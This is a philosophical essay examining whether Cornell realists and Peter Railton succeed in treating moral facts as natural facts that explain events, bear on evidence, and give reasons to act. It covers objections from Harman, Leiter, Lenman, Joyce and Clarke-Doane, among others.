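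The method also needs a starting point that is roughly right. In chemistry this was largely luck. The seventeenth-century theory that matter consists of small bodies was wrong about almost everything, but it was right enough to build on because it held that the properties of those bodies determine the chemical properties of substances. Boyd thinks ethics was better placed, since it is hardly an accident that human beings can recognise many of one another's needs. But recognising that a stranger is hungry is not the same as believing that it would be good to feed him. Elizabeth Tropman objects that observation cannot account for our first moral beliefs, such as the belief that causing pain is normally wrong, and she thinks we know these a priori. Boyd's answer supports his account of knowledge only if he is right that goodness consists in meeting needs.

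If Boyd is right about method, a moral conclusion rests on evidence together with other moral beliefs. If needless cruelty is wrong, the fact that the children burned the cat for fun is evidence that they acted wrongly. We can question the belief about cruelty, but only with the help of further moral beliefs and evidence. An "ought" still never follows from an "is" alone, so Hume's gap remains. But the gap no longer prevents evidence from supporting moral beliefs, because physical theory has a gap of the same kind.

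### Is the reasoning circular?

Hung, in *Controversies on Cornell Realism* (2023), argues that the Hitler example begs the question. The argument is that if Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have ordered the Final Solution; he did order it; therefore, he was depraved. Hung calls this a tautology because the first premise assumes that the order was immoral. The same form of argument would prove that a woman who had an abortion was depraved, but anyone who thinks abortion is permissible would reject its first premise.

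The inference from a terrible act to a depraved character isn't a tautology, because people sometimes do terrible things out of ignorance or under threat. The abortion argument fails to persuade because its premise is controversial, which would also make an argument in physics unpersuasive. Hung is right that the example doesn't help someone who doubts that there are any moral facts. But Sturgeon was answering the charge that moral facts would explain nothing even if they existed, and he can legitimately assume that they exist to test that charge.

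In *Science, Ethics and Observation*, Lenman (2013) takes up Nick Zangwill's more precise version of the complaint. Almost any claim has observable consequences if we can add whatever assumptions we like, so in a good test the added assumptions have support independent of the claim being tested. Sturgeon can partly meet this demand. Our reasons for thinking that only a depraved person would order a massacre come from what we know of other people, and do not depend on a prior judgment about Hitler. They do depend on other moral beliefs, just as a physicist's assumptions depend on other physics. The remaining question is whether anything supports moral beliefs as a whole in the way that physics is supported by its successes.

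Lenman argues that Boyd cannot cite moral progress as evidence that our moral methods work, in the way that technological progress is evidence for scientific methods. If we told Plato and Aristotle about aeroplanes, computers and modern medicine, they would be impressed, because they knew enough to see that flying is hard without knowing any modern mechanics. If we told them that slavery is illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread, neither would take this as a sign that we had learned something, since Aristotle approved of slavery and Plato deplored democracy. And if history had gone the other way and we had come to admire slavery, we would be calling that progress.

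Boyd's best reply is that we can recognise some moral progress without assuming our own morality. Aristotle defended slavery partly on the ground that some people lack the capacity to deliberate and are slaves by nature. The evidence is against this claim about human beings, so an honest Aristotle would have to give up that defence by his own standards. But the reply does not work against someone who gets all such facts right and still sees nothing wrong with slavery. Lenman reports that Boyd later compared moral theories to advice of the form "If you want to achieve the aims of moral practice, classify things this way". As Lenman points out, the question then becomes which aims are correct, and observation does not obviously answer it.

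### Relevant explanations and best explanations

Sturgeon's test shows at most that moral facts are relevant to explaining some things. Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, objects that relevance is the wrong standard. Realists argue that we may believe in whatever figures in the best explanation of our experience, so they have to show that moral explanations are the best ones. Leiter judges explanations by their simplicity and by how many kinds of fact they explain. The rivals he considers include Freud's theory of conscience and evolutionary accounts of altruism. He says both have successfully explained other things, whereas empirical researchers make no use of moral facts.

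Woodworth's case shows how strong this objection is. He was vain and indecisive, he didn't follow through on his commitments, and he was indifferent to the people he was meant to rescue. Once we know all that, it seems pointless to add that he was no damned good. Sturgeon answers that this adds nothing because, in Woodworth's case, being no damned good consisted in having those traits. We discover this about bad character, as we discovered that water is H2O. If so, the moral and non-moral explanations describe the same cause, so they do not compete.

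That removes the conflict, but it does not show that we need the moral description. Boyd and Brink argue that we do, because it groups cases that otherwise have little in common. Pain can have many physical bases, and someone who described only those could not make the simple prediction that a runner will stop because he is in pain. Similarly, knowing that a person is depraved may help us predict what she will do in a situation unlike any she has faced before. This is plausible for words like "cruel" and "dishonest" but less so for "wrong", since wrong acts vary so much that knowing an act was wrong tells us little about what will follow from it.

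Leiter's rival explanations also explain less than they may appear to. An evolutionary theory might explain why human beings condemn cruelty, but it would not explain why you condemned these children today unless it included the fact that they were being cruel to a cat. If the wrongness of the act consists in that cruelty, the moral fact is part of the evolutionary explanation too. But this defence relies heavily on identifying the wrongness with the cruelty, and Harman would ask what evidence there is for doing so. Majors (2007) argues in *Moral explanation* that moral properties are indispensable in explanation, but also urges non-naturalists to stay open to moral causes. Even a successful moral explanation might therefore favour realism without favouring naturalism.

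### Do moral explanations behave like scientific ones?

Oliveira and Perrine grant that moral facts figure in legitimate and useful explanations, but deny that this makes them natural. Scientific explanations, they argue, earn special trust because communities of researchers replicate and criticise them, and because researchers aim at precision and consistency even when this takes great effort. Everyday moral explanations have no such history. Pain, in their view, is a natural property because biologists and psychologists appeal to it.

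Hung replies that this describes the present state of moral inquiry, and that psychology was once in the same position. A Cornell realist can also say that historians' explanations concern natural facts, even though historians run few experiments. Sturgeon's account of the opposition to slavery is such an explanation, and evidence could refute it. Finding that slavery in Latin America was as brutal as slavery in Virginia would seriously weaken the account.

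Oliveira and Perrine also argue that moral properties lack two features that natural properties typically have. The first is sensitivity to empirical breakthroughs. The discovery of oxygen overturned the old theory of combustion, but no laboratory result produced the movement against slavery or the campaigns for civil rights, and relativity did not change anyone's ethics. Hung answers that industrialisation and modern science have changed moral opinion a great deal. But a change in society can alter people's opinions without giving them evidence. Oliveira and Perrine's own example of the growing resistance to industrial farming supports a better answer, because research on the suffering of farm animals bears directly on whether such farming is wrong.

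The other feature is testability. Oliveira and Perrine ask what experiment could confirm Rawls's theory of justice. Hung suggests a survey in which people choose a social structure without knowing their place in it, and he has tried one on his students. Oliveira and Perrine had already rejected surveys, arguing that asking microbiologists what they believe is not an experiment in microbiology. They seem right, since a survey about justice provides evidence of people's opinions rather than of what is just.

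Oliveira and Perrine are less convincing about envy. A psychologist could test whether envious people feel inferior when they meet someone who outdoes them. Oliveira and Perrine say that this would detect only a disposition, and that the psychologist could accept the result while denying that the person had any ethical property. But if pain is not reducible to its physical basis, a sceptic could equally say that experiments on pain detect only behaviour and activity in the nervous system. Oliveira and Perrine still accept pain as a natural property, so they need another reason to treat the two cases differently.

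### Does the gap return when we ask what to do?

Hung accepts that moral properties have causes and effects, but he argues that they also have the normative role of guiding action, and that empirical methods can study only their causes and effects. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, most people obeyed orders to give a victim what they believed were electric shocks. This result helps us predict obedience, but we cannot use it to determine whether the obedience was justified. Likewise, if we learned that Hitler ordered some obscure policy, his depravity might help explain the order, but we would still have to examine the policy to know whether it was wrong. Hung concludes that Cornell realism supports an empirical moral psychology but leaves the is-ought gap in place for ethics proper.

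The Cornell realists never claimed to have closed the is-ought gap, so they can agree that Milgram's result alone supports no "ought". The result does give us a reason to limit the power of those who give commands when we combine it with the belief that people should not hurt the innocent on command. Hung accepts that the experiment has such implications once we assume some moral principle, so the dispute is about whether we are entitled to that principle.

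Hung's stronger point is that physicists largely agree about the theories they take for granted, while moral philosophers disagree about theirs, including the consequentialism that Boyd assumes. Boyd expects such disagreement because the subject is complicated and class interests distort people's thinking. That explains how people could keep disagreeing even if there were a fact to find, but it doesn't help us determine who is right. When people who agree on the medical facts dispute abortion, the method may leave each side with consistent beliefs and no observation to decide between them. Boyd's case for moral knowledge is much better where people share the background beliefs, as they now do about slavery and about children who burn cats for fun.

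## Can rightness be reduced to facts about interests, and would everyone have reason to heed it?

Boyd's method needs moral beliefs to start from. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts instead with what is good for a particular person, a notion that even a complete moral sceptic can accept. He builds an account of rightness from this notion and argues that rightness in this sense helps explain how societies change.

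### What is good for a person

Railton calls a person's wants, conscious or unconscious, their subjective interests. He compares them to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the person and the circumstances, and similar facts explain why a person wants something. But people often want things out of ignorance or confusion, so wanting a thing does not make it good for them.

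Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his surroundings and never errs in choosing means to his ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position, rather than what he wants for himself as he is, because their needs differ. Lonnie, for example, could use information that Lonnie-Plus already has. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

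Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the effects of various drinks make clear fluids good for him. These facts are Lonnie's objective interest. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids because of these facts, and his recommendation does not make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of uranium decay. The laws make the probability one fifth, and the physicist's opinion merely reflects it.

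For Railton, something is good for a person if it would satisfy one of their objective interests. It is intrinsically good for them if it does so without reference to any other interest. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means, while health may be good for him in itself. Railton does not assume that everyone has the same intrinsic interests, and admits that some people may need things that the rest of us find repulsive.

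### From interests to rightness

Moral assessment mainly concerns conduct that affects several people's interests, and it does not simply favour the strongest party. Railton therefore proposes that right actions are those that are instrumentally rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. An action is right to the extent that it brings about what is intrinsically good for all the people it affects. This view resembles utilitarianism, but Railton does not assume that happiness is the only good.

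Adding up different people's interests requires comparing them. Railton proposes that we imagine being each person and ask which interest it would matter more to us to have satisfied. He assumes that fully informed people would give roughly the same answers, which he recognises is a strong assumption.

On this account, a fact about what ought to be the case is a special kind of fact about what is the case. Railton uses a roof that collapsed under snow to show how such a fact can explain something. We might say that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight, when they were only two by six. This explains the collapse because builders want roofs to stay up, and what that requires is fairly definite. We could restate the "ought" as a conditional, saying that if a roof of that design is to bear that much snow, it needs rafters of at least two by eight. Snow also destroys roofs that don't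 meet such requirements, and Railton looks for processes that similarly weed out wants and social practices.

Wants change through trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and feels better the next morning. After falling ill on more trips, he comes to want clear drinks when he feels this way, though he may never learn that he was dehydrated. What was good for him helps explain how his wants changed. His beliefs cannot explain the change in the same way, because believing that milk was good for him would not have stopped it from making him worse.

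In societies, this process works through unrest. When a society discounts a group's interests, the group may become discontented, even if everyone believes the society is just. Morale may fall and authority may weaken before anyone's moral opinions change, which helps explain why people later come to think the society unjust. Their pressure then moves its norms towards counting more people's interests. Repression can prevent this, as can an upbringing that teaches people to want little. Railton expects norms to come closest to rightness on matters like theft and aggression, where almost anyone can harm anyone else, and to lag on slavery and caste. He does not claim that progress is steady, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for centuries.

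The case for the social process is weaker than the case for the individual one. A group's pressure depends on its power to cause trouble, whereas rightness gives equal weight to the interests of people who have no such power. Railton concedes that we could expect at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilise. Children and future generations cannot mobilise, so he has to appeal to other people's identification with them. He also concedes that his broad historical patterns cannot distinguish his theory from close rivals, such as one on which the distribution of benefits matters as well as the total.

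### A proposal in place of a proof

Railton says that no proof can link the normative to the empirical. He offers his accounts of goodness and rightness as "reforming" definitions, which propose how to use the words rather than report what people already mean by them. Someone can agree that a practice is rational from the impartial point of view and still ask whether it is right. Railton replies that nothing can close such questions, because nobody can prove or disprove a definition. He thinks we should judge a definition by whether it lets the word keep its role in evaluation and whether it contributes to good empirical theories. The inference from interests to rightness still needs a premise containing the word "right", so Hume's gap remains, but Railton gives a reason to accept that premise.

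The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Railton with the Cornell realists because he too treats moral facts as natural facts with a role in explanation. Unlike them, he states in non-moral terms what rightness consists in, and he relies on the usefulness of a definition, whereas Boyd relies on causal regulation. This exposes him to the charge of changing the subject.

Greif (2023) makes this objection in *Ethics and Naturalism*. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, but Railton arrived at his definitions largely by reflection. Greif cannot see how research could show whether animals' interests count, or whether we should maximise the good or honour it, for instance by refusing to sacrifice one person to save ten. He adds that if definitions were this easy, we could define H2O as "manna" and then say that manna causes erosion.

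The manna example is a weaker objection than it seems. Manna so defined would exist and cause erosion, and one could object only that it did not deserve the name. Railton guards against such definitions by requiring that "right" keep its evaluative role. But Greif is correct that we cannot decide between maximising and honouring the good by observation alone. Railton needs moral judgment to choose his definition, just as Boyd needs it to revise a theory, so he has not found a way to establish moral principles without moral premises.

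### Can anyone be fully informed?

Lonnie-Plus needs to know only a few things that Lonnie doesn't, but an adviser who knew everything would be a very different person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Don Loeb objected in 1995 that full knowledge might leave someone suicidally depressed, neurotic or mad, and that we have no reason to think such a person's advice would reflect what is good for us. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that full information is possible. What we know affects what our experiences are like, so someone who knows everything cannot know what it is like to live in partial ignorance, as everyone does. But the adviser has to judge what such lives are like.

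Railton anticipated part of this. He notes that asking people about their preferences can change them, and that giving someone full knowledge may disturb the wants we were trying to discover. He treats this as a problem of measurement. If objective interests are the underlying facts, an adviser who goes mad is no longer a reliable guide to those interests, but the interests themselves have not changed. He also suggests that we could work out the adviser's wants piecemeal, from what we know about how limited changes in belief alter desires, provided the order of the changes does not affect the final result. With a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, we would not need the adviser at all.

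This reply also helps against Greif's complaint that Railton makes morality depend on the wants of idealised people. But physics can explain what makes the probability one fifth in the uranium case without mentioning an ideal physicist, and Railton has no comparable theory of interests. He identifies the relevant facts as the ones the adviser would rely on, so it is unclear what makes those facts count as someone's good if the advice does not. We can explain why dehydration is bad for someone without an adviser, because we know what it does to people. But we have no such theory for a choice between two careers. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts are most serious there, since the adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside.

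Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a further problem about intrinsic interests. David is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, though there is only boring news. Unknown to him, there is a music festival near his apartment, and listening to music is intrinsically good for him. Zhuang asks how we could tell that a fully informed David would want him to go, and finds trouble in every answer:

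- If we cannot tell, David's good rests on an unexplained preference of his own, and the account is circular.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind and is not independent of it.
- If we can tell because a fully informed David would love music, that gives the actual David no reason to go, since music may leave him cold.

Railton can answer each of these. Facts about David's constitution could determine what he would want even if nobody else could work it out. Objective interests must be independent of what people think they are, but they can still depend on people's psychology, including David's tastes. The adviser must also consider David as he actually is, including his ability to acquire new tastes, and would not send him to the festival if he would get nothing out of it. Zhuang's argument is therefore less troubling than the older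 objections, but it shows how little Railton says about where intrinsic interests come from, since efficient reasoning about means cannot supply them.

### The knave and the amoralist

Even a perfect account of interests would leave a practical argument that Railton finds in Hume:

1. If there were moral facts, they would give every rational being a reason to act morally, whatever that being desired.
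2. What a person has reason to do depends on that person's ends.
3. So there are no moral facts.

The kind of reason described in step 1 is called a categorical reason. Railton accepts step 2 and rejects step 1, using Hume's own "sensible knave", who lies, cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and then ask, "But what is that to me?" He understands what he is saying, because he can tell institutions that are just from those that people merely regard as just, and he uses the difference in his schemes. He thinks moralists have invented myths about justice, such as that it is its own reward. But he thinks they have invented myths about wealth too, such as that the rich are never truly happy, and he does not conclude that wealth does not exist.

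Railton holds that moral requirements still apply to the knave, and he compares them with requirements of logic. Suppose a man has confused two old acquaintances and holds contradictory beliefs about them. Logically, he ought not to hold both beliefs, even though finding the contradiction among countless trivial memories would take enormous effort and he may have no good reason to make it. Similarly, the knave's conduct is irrational from the impartial point of view, whether or not he cares about that point of view.

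Brink argues for a similar conclusion using the amoralist, who makes moral judgments but is unmoved by them. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman calls the view that such a person is possible "externalism" and regards Brink's 1989 book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* as its most significant recent defence. Brink denies both that moral considerations necessarily motivate and that they necessarily provide reasons. These claims differ because a depressed person may have good reason to help a friend but feel no inclination to.

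Some non-cognitivists reply that an amoralist who calls an act "wrong" means only that other people call it wrong. This may be true of some amoralists, but not of Railton's knave, who distinguishes what is just from what people regard as just. Another complaint is that externalism gives good people "one thought too many", because they must first want to do whatever is right and only then care about justice. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* answers that an externalist can say the virtuous person also cares about justice directly.

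### Is it still morality without binding reasons?

Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, distinguishes two senses in which philosophers call moral requirements categorical. One is that the requirements apply to people whatever they desire, and the other is that they give everyone a real reason to comply. Rules of etiquette apply even to people who despise etiquette, but such people may have no reason to follow them. Railton's moral requirements also apply to people who may have no reason to comply, which is why many philosophers deny that he is a full-blooded moral realist.

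Richard Joyce argues that binding reasons are a "non-negotiable" part of our idea of morality. If natural facts are the only facts, and they do not give everyone reasons, then there are no moral facts. Finlay compares this to our reasons for denying that there are witches. A witch must have magical powers, and nobody has them. A naturalist can reply with the example of atoms, which people once defined as indivisible. When physicists split them, nobody concluded that there were no atoms. The dispute is over whether binding reasons are essential to morality, as magic is to witches, or can be given up, as indivisibility was for atoms.

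Our practice of blaming people provides some evidence about whether everyone has reason to act morally. Russ Shafer-Landau argues that it would be unfair to blame someone for breaking a rule they had no reason to follow, and that we can fairly blame wrongdoers whatever they desire. He concludes that wrongdoers must have had reasons to do otherwise. Finlay answers that we can blame a person for acting immorally without accusing them of acting irrationally. The case of Hitler supports this answer. Railton finds it odd to call Hitler consummately evil while denying that he morally ought not to have acted as he did, and we condemn Hitler without first checking whether mass murder served his ends. This is good evidence that moral requirements apply regardless of desires. It does not refute Joyce, who can say that when we condemn Hitler, we assume he had a reason to stop.

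Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, considers a similar complaint against a hedonist's account of a person's good. The hedonist can reply that "rational command" may be a philosopher's idea that isn't central to ordinary talk, and that its sceptical consequences mean it needs more support than it has had. A naturalist can say the same about morality. That reply leaves Joyce's claim unproven, but the naturalist must still explain why morality matters more than etiquette. Railton's answer is that people care deeply about justifying their conduct from a standpoint wider than their own, and many have given their lives for religions and ideologies that claimed to offer one. This explains why morality matters to most of us, though not to the knave. Railton's remedy for the knave is that we should arrange our lives together so that moral conduct more often serves the ends people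 actually have.

Derek Parfit's normativity objection is that moral facts and natural facts seem to be obviously different kinds of fact. Moral facts concern what matters and what we have reason to do, while natural facts concern the structure of the world and its causal laws. Railton can reply that moral facts typically give people reasons but do not have to. Mark Schroeder replies instead that reasons are natural. He holds, roughly, that a person has a reason to do something if it would help satisfy one of their desires, and he explains all other normative notions in terms of reasons. The link between reasons and desires is synthetic, which would explain why the two seem so different.

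Schroeder's reply shows that things can seem different and still be the same, as water and H2O once did. But the reply does not by itself give the knave a reason to be just, because that still depends on whether justice would promote something he wants. Copp (1991), in *Moral realism*, argues that Brink's approach also fails to explain the normativity of moral judgment, so externalism does not remove the demand for an explanation.

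### Does knowing what we ought to do settle what to do?

For the sake of argument, Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants the realist that we ought to kill one person to save five, that we have most reason to do it, and that we know all this. But there is another property, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin", and we ought-twin not to kill the one. We still have to decide which property to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought does not help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin. Learning which property the English word "ought" names would not help either.

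A realist might answer that "ought" marks a deeper division in reality than "ought-twin". Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from Matti Eklund, in which two communities have different standards for what is "tasty" and one standard happens to pick out foods containing a particular chemical element. That standard would be more fundamental, but it would not give its community better taste. A realist might also deny that there are any twin properties, but we would still have to decide whether to act on the one property left. Or a realist might say that knowing what we ought to do just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if settling is a factual relation, it has a twin too, and if it is a commitment, the non-cognitivist was right that facts do not settle what to do.

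Clarke-Doane accepts that there are moral facts, and his argument does not show otherwise. It applies to every view on which "ought" states a fact, including Parfit's. He allows that we have most reason to kill the one, but on his view the decision remains open, so adding categorical reasons would not settle it either. If he is right, giving up categorical reasons does not put Railton at a disadvantage here. The argument is a problem for realists who hoped that moral knowledge would settle what to do, but Railton never promised that to anyone who does not already care about the impartial point of view.

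Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need moral knowledge to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but perhaps not that helping would be good. A reductive naturalist can welcome this example, because on Railton's account the danger to the child is one of the facts that make helping right. Someone who responds to that danger is already responding to part of what rightness consists in.
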